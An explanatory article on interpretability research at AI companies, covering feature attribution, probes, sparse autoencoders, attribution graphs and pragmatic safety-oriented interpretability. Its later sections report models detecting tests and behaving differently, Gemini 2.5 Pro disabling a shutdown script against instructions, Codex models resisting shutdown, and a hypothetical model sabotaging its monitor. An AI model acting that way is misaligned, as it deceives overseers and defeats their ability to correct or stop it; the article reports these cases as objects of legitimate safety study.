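# Interpretability and trustworthy-AI research inside AI companies, and how it relates to safety work

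## What interpretability, explainable AI, trustworthy AI and AI safety mean

Interpretability is research that aims to help people understand what an AI model computes and why. It is needed because nobody writes out the rules that a neural network follows. Instead, developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs improve. They can get a capable system this way without knowing what those numbers jointly do, and they almost never know, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

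AI companies pursue two kinds of interpretability, for different audiences. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research tradition that produces explanations of a model's individual outputs or overall behaviour, mostly for people who use the model or answer for it, such as doctors, loan officers and regulators. Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact, though researchers dispute how broadly the word "mechanistic" should apply. The companies that fund it justify it mainly by safety. According to Sharkey and colleagues, most explainable-AI methods for neural networks address the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?", while mechanistic work addresses "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" They also describe an older approach, still active, that avoids both questions by using models simple enough to read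 directly, such as small decision trees.

### Trustworthy, responsible, safe, aligned

Trustworthy AI is the umbrella term that standards bodies and many companies use for reliability, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and explainability. The best-known American list comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that NIST is now revising, lists seven characteristics. A trustworthy system works accurately and reliably, is safe, withstands attacks and failures, protects privacy and limits harmful bias. The people responsible for it are open about it and accountable for it, and those who use or oversee it can understand how it works and what its outputs mean. An expert group convened by the European Union drew up its own seven requirements in 2019. As Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) recount in their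 survey *Explainable AI*, the group placed explanation under transparency, which is listed alongside requirements such as human oversight, privacy and accountability. Making a model understandable is therefore a small part of both lists. NIST warns that the characteristics can conflict, so an organisation may have to give up some accuracy for interpretability, or some interpretability for privacy. Responsible AI is the company function that turns such principles into reviews, tools and documentation for products.

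AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm from models that act against their developers' intentions. NIST's list also includes "safe", in a milder sense taken from engineering standards. In that sense, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". Safety researchers at AI companies also worry a good deal about behavior outside defined conditions, such as a model behaving well in tests and differently afterwards. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a model's aims and conduct match its developers' intentions.

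These fields use the same words with different and sometimes opposite meanings. NIST defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in the context of its purpose. By these definitions, the interpretability teams at AI laboratories work on explainability. Long and colleagues report another convention, which reserves "interpretable" for models that are understandable by design and "explainable" for techniques that make results understandable, but they don't separate the two terms in their own survey. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) uses "explainability" more loosely, for any attempt at a human-readable justification, even one that does not reflect the model's real internal logic. A method's label is therefore a poor guide to what it does, and it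 is more informative to ask what evidence the method uses and who receives the result.

### A loan score and a probe

A small example shows what an explanation in the XAI tradition looks like. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × missed payments,

with income in tens of thousands. An applicant with income 4 and two missed payments scores 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. The average applicant has income 5 and half a missed payment, so the average score is 2.5 − 0.4 = 2.1. The applicant wants to know where the missing 1.7 went.

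A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the output. For a formula like this one, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines that share as the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (4 − 5) = −0.5 |
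| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 × (2 − 0.5) = −1.2 |

The two attributions add up to −1.7, the whole gap. Missed payments cost this applicant more than twice as much as income did.

The rule is a special case of SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method. SHAP starts from the average prediction and reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, recording how far the expected score moves at each step. The order makes no difference in the loan formula if income and missed payments vary independently, but it does in a more complicated model, because an input can matter more once another is known. SHAP therefore averages the steps over every possible order. The idea comes from game theory, where the economist Lloyd Shapley used it to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only this division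 meets three conditions: the contributions must add up to the model's output, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present.

Those guarantees hold, but they are narrow. The attributions do not show whether 0.8 is a fair weight to put on a missed payment, or why the bank's data led to it. They also depend on the point of comparison. If this applicant is compared with people who earn exactly what she does, income drops out of the explanation, although the model has not changed.

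Suppose the bank has a language model write the refusal letter, with the attributions included in its input, and the letter gives low income as the main reason, which the table shows is wrong. The model may have made a mistake, or it may have had the correct information and written something else. A feature attribution could rank the input words by their influence on the letter, but that would not show which happened. A probe addresses the question more directly by testing what the model represents internally while it writes.

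As a language model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer; these are its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect whether a model represents a given concept. To build one for falsehood, a researcher collects statements that she knows to be true or false, records the model's activations on each, and fits a formula that separates the two groups. The formula is often a weighted sum, much like the loan score, except that its inputs are activations instead of facts about a person. She then applies it to the activations behind the sentence in the letter. (The loan formula itself offers nothing to probe, since no hidden step lies between its inputs and its output.)

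A positive reading would be evidence that the model carried the information "this is false". It would not prove that the model used that information, because probes detect correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues stress. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, that many early probing methods seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model's representations, because the experiments were not carefully designed. Results like these are why researchers ask for a baseline, a simpler method to compare the new one against.

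Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding to or removing from its activations while it runs. Researchers can use it to test whether a pattern affects what the model writes or is only correlated with it, for example by adding the "falsehood" pattern and checking whether the output changes. A probe also requires the researcher to choose the concept in advance. To look for concepts that nobody thought to name, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

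Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders are white-box methods, which use a model's internals. Black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. SHAP in its general form is a black-box method because it only needs to query the model. Reading the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is also a black-box method because that text is an output, even though it looks like a view of the model's internals. Google DeepMind (2025) accordingly describes chain-of-thought monitoring as complementing interpretability research.

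### Two lineages

The explanation methods came out of work on classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME, a method that explains individual predictions from any type of model. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, such as a text with some words deleted, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in this sum are the explanation, and they hold only for inputs close to the original.

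In their best demonstration, they applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out examples right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A human reader could recognise this fault at once from the explanation, but not from the accuracy figure.

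The SHAP paper, published a year later from the same university, showed that LIME and five other methods all explain an output in the same additive form. In May 2017 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a four-year programme called Explainable AI. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the target as an end user who depends on a system's decisions or recommendations, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue. Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The programme counted an explanation as effective if, in experiments, it improved people's understanding of the system, their performance on a task, or their sense of when to trust the system.

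The other lineage began with the study of individual neurons. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, credits Chris Olah, with whom he later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, with one of the first systematic attempts to open up a network and understand all of its pieces. Olah worked on this at Google, then OpenAI, then Anthropic. In early work on image models, researchers found single neurons that responded to recognisable things and traced how those neurons combined. For example, a car-detecting neuron responded to wheel detectors firing below the body of a car. A group of connected parts that together carry out a behaviour became known as a circuit.

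Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for this work in 2020, partly to reject what most people then meant by interpretability. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier and which were meeting growing scepticism. He and several colleagues kept the term when they left OpenAI for Anthropic, and in 2021 they turned from images to language. Academic language researchers had already been training probes since about 2016, at first to find out whether a network's internal states held information about grammar and other linguistic structure. The probes that safety teams use today come from that research, which was separate from both Olah's circle and DARPA's programme.

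### Where the teams sit

Companies now do research in both lineages. Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, keep mechanistic interpretability close to their safety research. Enterprise vendors, which sell AI software to other businesses, have more reason to explain individual decisions. The table shows the usual division of labour, though companies divide the work less neatly in practice.

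| Team | Who relies on its work | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability team at a frontier laboratory | The laboratory's own safety researchers | What does the model compute on the way to its answer? |
| Alignment team at a frontier laboratory | The people who decide on training and release | Does the model have aims that its developers did not intend? |
| Responsible-AI office | Product teams and company lawyers | Does this product meet the company's principles, and can the company document it? |
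| Trustworthy-AI group at an enterprise vendor | Customers such as banks, and their regulators | Can the customer account for this decision? |

Anthropic says its Interpretability team's mission is to understand how large language models work internally, "as a foundation for AI safety ...". Its Alignment team studies the risks of models and ways to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless. Its Frontier Red Team examines what models can do in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous operation. Its Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI and works with the company's policy and safeguards staff. That team's concerns are closer to those of a responsible-AI office, so even a company founded around safety does not fully separate safety work from responsible-AI work. At Google DeepMind, Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe their AGI Safety and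 Alignment Team as the main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future). They say the team now focuses more on getting its work into production.

In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that every frontier laboratory had a team working to understand what its own AI was doing. Much of this work feeds into alignment audits, which are structured searches for unwanted aims or behaviour in a model, usually before release. Developers publish these results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its tests and safeguards. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, wrote that same month that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability.

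For vendors, the pressure often comes from law. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where lenders can't use opaque models because the law requires them to explain their decisions. Vendors also borrow the vocabulary of safety. Sengupta and colleagues work at AryaXAI Alignment Labs, the research arm of a company that sells explanation tools. They argue that mechanistic interpretability should be a design principle for alignment, and in the same paper they recommend DL-Backtrace, an attribution method that one of them helped create.

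People with four different views of what this work is for compete for researchers, money and influence over releases. Amodei wants researchers to be able to interpret whole models well enough to reliably detect most of their problems before those models become overwhelmingly powerful. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should give up the goal of complete understanding and choose work they can test on today's models and connect to concrete safety problems. Researchers in the explainable-AI tradition judge an explanation by how useful it is to the users, customers and regulators who must rely on a system or answer for it. Sceptics hold that a company worried about serious harm would do better to put its safety effort elsewhere, for instance into testing how models behave and limiting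 what they can do.

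## The case for reverse-engineering whole models

Safety testers can look only for failures they have thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. Researchers who want to reverse-engineer whole models hope to get around both limits. If they knew what every part of a model did, they could go through the parts and find a dangerous one without guessing beforehand what the danger would be.

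Eric Ho runs the interpretability company Goodfire. In its *On Optimism for Interpretability*, he proposes comparing a model's internals before and after an update to show developers what changed, "even when we're not sure what to specifically look for". His example is the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering to its users. OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was off before the release but had no tool for tracing that feeling to a cause.

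### Amodei's deadline and Gao's debugger

The best-known statement of this view is an April 2025 essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He wants developers to be able to give a finished model a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). They would then retrain the model and scan it again, as a doctor uses one MRI to diagnose a disease and another to see whether the treatment is working. He doesn't think observing behaviour can replace the scan, because the tester is trying to detect deceit itself. He likens it to trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be informative but shouldn't be relied on.

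Amodei says Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He bets that a true "MRI for AI", one that works even on very advanced systems, will take five to ten years. He also thinks that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so such systems may well arrive before the MRI does. This is why he calls it a race and wants export controls on chips to China, which he hopes would give interpretability research an extra year or two.

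His evidence that the scan would be useful is weaker than his argument for wanting it. In one Anthropic experiment, a "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively. But the blue teams knew the model had a flaw, which made their task easier than discovering a danger that nobody suspects.

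Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the same aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defining it as fully understanding how neural networks work. He gives two reasons. First, different explanations of a model's behavior can predict the same outputs. An honest model and a scheming one, which secretly pursues its own aims, may look identical while people are watching. Gao compares mechanistic understanding to a programmer's debugger, which exposes wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know she was making. Second, future systems will probably be very different from present ones, and a developer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working. Gao presents this as his own opinion and not necessarily his team's. Critics reply that a large model contains more detail than any person could take in.

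### Why one neuron may carry several concepts

The obvious way to understand a network part by part is to find out what each neuron does, and this worked for some neurons in image models. But when Amodei's colleagues turned to language models in 2021, they found that the vast majority of neurons were polysemantic, meaning that each responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

Their main explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons instead of its own neuron. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this from polysemanticity, which means that one neuron responds to several things. Superposition implies polysemanticity, because some neurons must take part in more than one concept when there are more concepts than neurons, but a neuron may also be polysemantic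 for other reasons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model needs three concepts: cats, tax law and Hebrew. It can represent them as three directions, 120 degrees apart:

cats = (1, 0), tax law = (−0.5, 0.87), Hebrew = (−0.5, −0.87).

A later layer reads a concept by multiplying the two activations by the two numbers in that concept's direction and adding the results. When a text is only about cats, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for cats is 1 and the readings for the others are −0.5, which later layers can ignore. When a text is about both cats and tax law, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each concept reads only 0.5. This halves the signal, but such texts are rare, so the loss does little harm. A researcher who looks only at the first neuron sees its activation rise for cats and fall for both tax law and Hebrew, and can't give the neuron a sensible name.

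### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, researchers need to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this in three steps. Researchers first record a layer's activations, x, on a large number of texts. An encoder then turns each x into a much longer list of numbers, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, none of them negative. Each number says how strongly one dictionary item is present. Finally, a decoder multiplies each item's direction by its number and adds everything up to produce x̂, an imitation of the original activations. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

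loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the imitation. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use a little of every item for every text, and the items would mean nothing. With it, the cheapest account of a text uses few items, and the hope is that these match concepts a person would recognise. (The directions have a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could dodge the penalty by shrinking the numbers and stretching the directions.)

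The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly less accurate. Take the text about cats, with activations (1, 0), and let λ be 0.2. If the autoencoder gives cats a strength of 1, the error is 0 and the penalty is 0.2. If it gives cats 0.9, the error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, for a lower total of 0.19. Training therefore favors strengths that are too low. Some later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest items.

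In 2023 Anthropic used the method on a layer of 512 neurons and found more than 4,000 dictionary items, usually called features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A year later it applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found over 30 million features, which another AI model labeled. The researchers could also strengthen or weaken features. When they strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a correlation would be that the feature works as labeled.

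The list was far from complete. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that the researchers had no estimate of how many features there were, and that finding all of them might take more computing power than it took to train the model. Amodei later guessed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If he is right, 30 million is at most 3% of them. The gap matters more for his argument than for a narrower one, because a danger nobody has thought of could lie anywhere among the concepts not yet found.

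The features also turned out to be less precise than they had seemed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that by 2024 and 2025, different teams mapping the same model were getting different results. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. The feature maps generally failed to beat simpler methods in practical tasks such as lie detection. Goodfire retired its public demonstration built on sparse autoencoders in February 2026, according to a notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

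### Attribution graphs

Even a perfect dictionary would only list concepts, without showing how the model gets from one to the next. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study in which it tried to trace those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, using what it called attribution graphs.

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each word. The researchers began by replacing the blocks of neurons with a trained substitute called a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the neurons' output from their input, using a small number of readable features. Wherever its prediction was wrong on a given prompt, the researchers added the difference back as an "error" term, so that the patched model gave exactly the same output as the original.

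The researchers then held the attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt. This made the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features, much like the loan score, so they could calculate each contribution exactly. They followed the contributions back from the answer to the words of the prompt and removed the weak ones.

In one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the answer may have come partly from plain association.

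The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers still had to check it against the original Haiku. In Haiku, they suppressed the Texas features and put in the California features they had recorded on a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, swapping the state features should not have produced the capital of California.

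This is strong evidence, but only about one answer to one question. Anthropic said that its graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. The method also holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to some words and not others. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and researchers had traced only a small number, largely by hand. A graph also covers only what the model did on a prompt somebody chose to study, whereas the case for understanding whole models depends on prompts nobody has tried.

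### Models trained to be readable

Gao, of OpenAI, objected in a talk that transcoders only approximate the layers they replace, and that their errors compound (chrisg777 published notes on the talk as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). His team instead changed the training so that the model itself would be easier to understand.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models while forcing most of the weights (the strengths of the connections inside a network) to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then chose simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model by freezing parts at their average activation for as long as it could still do the task, and the parts left unfrozen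 made up the circuit.

The circuit for the quotation marks is small. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. At the end of the text, an attention step uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type.

The circuits were considerably easier to read because they were roughly 16 times smaller than those the team got by pruning ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Gao, posting as leogao (2025) in a post also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, points out that each circuit is "global", meaning that it explains how the model does the task in general, whereas an attribution graph explains a single prompt. Each circuit also goes down to individual neurons instead of stopping at whole layers.

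At a given size, a model with sparser weights is easier to understand but worse at predicting text. Making the models larger reduces this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the models that companies sell are thousands of times larger. OpenAI calls the work "a very ambitious bet" in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* and says the path to understanding its most powerful models is long. The team also had preliminary results from using sparse models to explain ordinary ones. Explaining ordinary models would matter more for safety, since no company is likely to deploy a much weaker model just because people can understand it.

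### Cammarata's claim that the neurons were readable all along

All of these methods assume that the neurons of an ordinary model are poor units to analyze. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, disputed this in an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He had helped to establish the view he was disputing. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he co-authored a 2020 paper on circuits in image models and in 2023 led an OpenAI project that could explain only about 2% of a language model's neurons.

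Cammarata starts from a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image model. The 2020 paper had used it as a clear example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron, because it fired for both cats and cars. He now says that the cat faces and car fronts share a V shape. Pool-table corners and the pointed fronts of bullet trains also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. On 30 October he revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

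Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns to detect one thing and then extends to related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On his account, the network groups concepts it treats as similar, whereas superposition packs unrelated concepts together because they are rarely active at the same time.

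He supports the claim with an audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model. He and his colleagues use current AI tools to examine what makes a neuron fire and check whether one description covers it. They count a neuron's positive and negative sides, its "poles", separately. The results below come from thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, a long blog post that quotes the essay, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

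| Model | Year | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | 1.7% of 307,200 neurons interpreted |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | About 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models and different tools. The two GPT-2 XL figures are closer to a fair comparison, and the increase between them is still very large. Sampling error can't explain it, since a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The main uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning.

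Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata counts too generously. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The 90% figure includes poles that have one main function and smaller, related ones. Counting poles separately also raises the figure, because a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative can count as two poles with one meaning each.

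The claim may also be impossible to disprove. Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron", meaning that nobody has found the right explanation yet. He describes a neuron in a frontier model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr", and translating the Bengali supported the same explanation. This was a good find, but a patient observer with a capable AI assistant can find something in common among the items in almost any list. A fairer test would be to write the description first, then use it to predict whether the neuron will fire on new texts.

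Work from outside Goodfire supports part of what he says. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that shared spelling distorts the usual measures of superposition. A neuron that fires for both meanings of "bank", the lender and the riverside, may be responding to the word rather than storing two concepts. Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise*, found that odd combinations of concepts recur across models with different designs and training, so they are not random. But they also describe these associations as "not-fully-intelligible", which is less encouraging for efforts to interpret them.

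The larger question for safety is how useful an inventory of neurons would be. Nanda worries that individually harmless neurons may do something harmful in combination. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons. Cammarata answers that each neuron researchers explain narrows down what its neighbours could mean, as in a crossword, so mapping the whole network may be easier than extracting a vague concept such as "deception" from neurons they don't yet understand. He also suggests that mapping the network might be most of what interpretability needs, but he labels this highly speculative.

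Cammarata also calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) credits him with separating observations, proposed explanations and speculation, and notes that he left the details of the language-model experiments to a companion paper. "Hypothesis" is the right word until other researchers can repeat the audit. Some of his admirers are also cautious. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about what follows. thezvi quotes an observer who said that the loudest praise came from OpenAI staff who don't work on interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Gao, thought the essay was fine.

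### Where the companies stand at the end of 2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up complete understanding as a goal. Anthropic, which set the 2027 target, has also shifted its priorities.

OpenAI's commitment is less clear. It published the weight-sparse work, and Gao still argues for reverse-engineering whole models, though he speaks only for himself. In November 2026 it agreed to let Goodfire's researchers work inside the company, one of four such agreements with outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will analyse models during training runs, for debugging and alignment, and that their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. This practical work on current models doesn't require understanding a whole network. Still, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's research when the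 two companies discussed an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Goodfire has staked the most on the idea. In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In the announcement, carried in SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026; the headline gives a lower figure), the company promised AI that people can understand, debug and design "like written software". For now it works on narrower problems. It retrains particular behaviours by targeting the parts of a model responsible for them, and it looks for new science inside biological models. One of these models yielded a possible new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease.

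## The case for interpretability aimed at present safety problems

An interpretability team can also start with a safety problem and learn only as much about the model as the problem requires. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team works this way and calls the approach pragmatic interpretability. Nanda and seven colleagues set out the full argument in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025. They were disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now worried them, which involves large models that reason at length in writing and act over many steps. Meanwhile, models had begun to misbehave in ways that researchers could study directly.

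Their leading example comes from Anthropic, a competitor, which ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action. A team of five under Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8%. The team derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and did not need to understand the rest of the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the extensive research behind them.

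### Proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's method starts from a distant aim, that the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) should go well. The researcher then picks a nearer goal toward it, which the team calls a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. That goal concerns future models, which nobody can study yet, so she also needs a proxy task that she can try on a current model and where failure would be clear. In this example, the proxy task is to suppress one test-aware behaviour in one existing model.

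She judges a proxy task by asking whether succeeding at it would convince her that she was closer to the North Star. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic deception. The Sonnet experiment may also have been flawed, because the subtracted direction might have contained some concept related to misbehaviour. In that case, the steering would have caused the misaligned acts instead of uncovering them. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but thinks researchers must check for it.

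The team came to value proxy tasks through its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 designing autoencoders that reconstructed activations more accurately at a given sparsity. Accuracy improved, but the team couldn't tell how much this mattered, because the error never reached zero and nobody knew how small it had to be. The team learned more when it tested a prediction on a task. It expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data. They mostly didn't, so the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, though it still rates them highly for finding things that nobody thought to look for.

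The choice of problem also depends on who is suited to work on it. Developers can fix many faults with better training data, and interpretability researchers have little to add there. They have more to offer on test awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Models can recognise text that another model wrote, which rules out most easy ways of making tests realistic, so knowing how to manipulate activations is an advantage. Google DeepMind also thinks interpretability researchers are unusually good at investigating one odd behaviour in depth and at testing rival explanations when there is no known correct answer to check them against.

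### Two weeks of curiosity

For exploratory projects that don't start with a task, the team recommends choosing a setting that resembles future systems, such as a model that reasons at length, and following one's curiosity for a fixed period (its own target is two weeks). The researcher then looks for a task that would show her insight is real, which can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention. If she can't find one, she may extend the period once, and after that she should drop the project. The team doesn't consider toy models and very small language models good settings, since their quirks may not carry over to large ones. By that standard, researchers working on models such as OpenAI's weight-sparse ones would have to show that their findings apply to large models.

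For example, in one project the team supervised, two researchers studied what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, word by word, and found that they differed sharply in only a few places. Many of these were sentence openings such as "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders a step. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait", it reconsidered fairly well. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack and that training had mostly taught it when to do so. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

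### The simplest method that works

Google DeepMind criticizes interpretability researchers, including its own team, for favoring elaborate techniques. It wants them to try prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought first, and to build something new only if those fail.

In the team's demonstration, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems one at a time in a computer terminal. It learned that if it asked for the next problem, the computer would shut it down before it had finished the set, and it could disable the shutdown script. Sometimes it did so, even when explicitly asked to let the shutdown happen. Its chain of thought suggested that it was trying to follow two incompatible instructions, one to finish the problems and the other to accept shutdown, although the behaviour looks like self-preservation. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute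 precedence, Gemini complied every time. They ended the investigation there, without examining the model's activations.

The explanation does not cover every model. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex programming models still occasionally resisted shutdown under the clearer prompt. The case was also easy, because Gemini's written reasoning contained the answer.

Google DeepMind concedes that much of this work is not mechanistic interpretability. Even the Sonnet experiment does not count as interpretability under the team's definitions, because the researchers used the model's internals to control the model rather than explain it. The team says it doesn't much care what people call the work.

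### One suspect act at a time

In a companion post, Google DeepMind says it expects this approach to help developers tell whether a model that misbehaves is scheming or merely confused. If a model inserts a security hole into the code that monitors it, for example, scheming would be a reason to raise the alarm, while confusion would need only an ordinary fix. The team describes this job as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration".

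Explaining one of a model's actions takes less evidence than proving the whole model safe, because an investigator only has to decide between a few explanations, not rule out every dangerous aim the model might have. Some of that evidence can come from the model's written reasoning. For instance, the investigator can have the model redo the rest of its reasoning 100 times from just before a particular sentence and 100 times from just after it. If the two sets of final answers differ, the sentence affected the answer.

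This is more achievable than Amodei's brain scan but more limited, since an investigator needs a suspect act to start from. Google DeepMind would use probes to find some of these acts. A probe takes very little compute to run, because it uses activations the model has already computed, so a developer can leave one on all the time. When a probe flags an act, a slower and more resource-intensive investigation can separate real misconduct from false positives.

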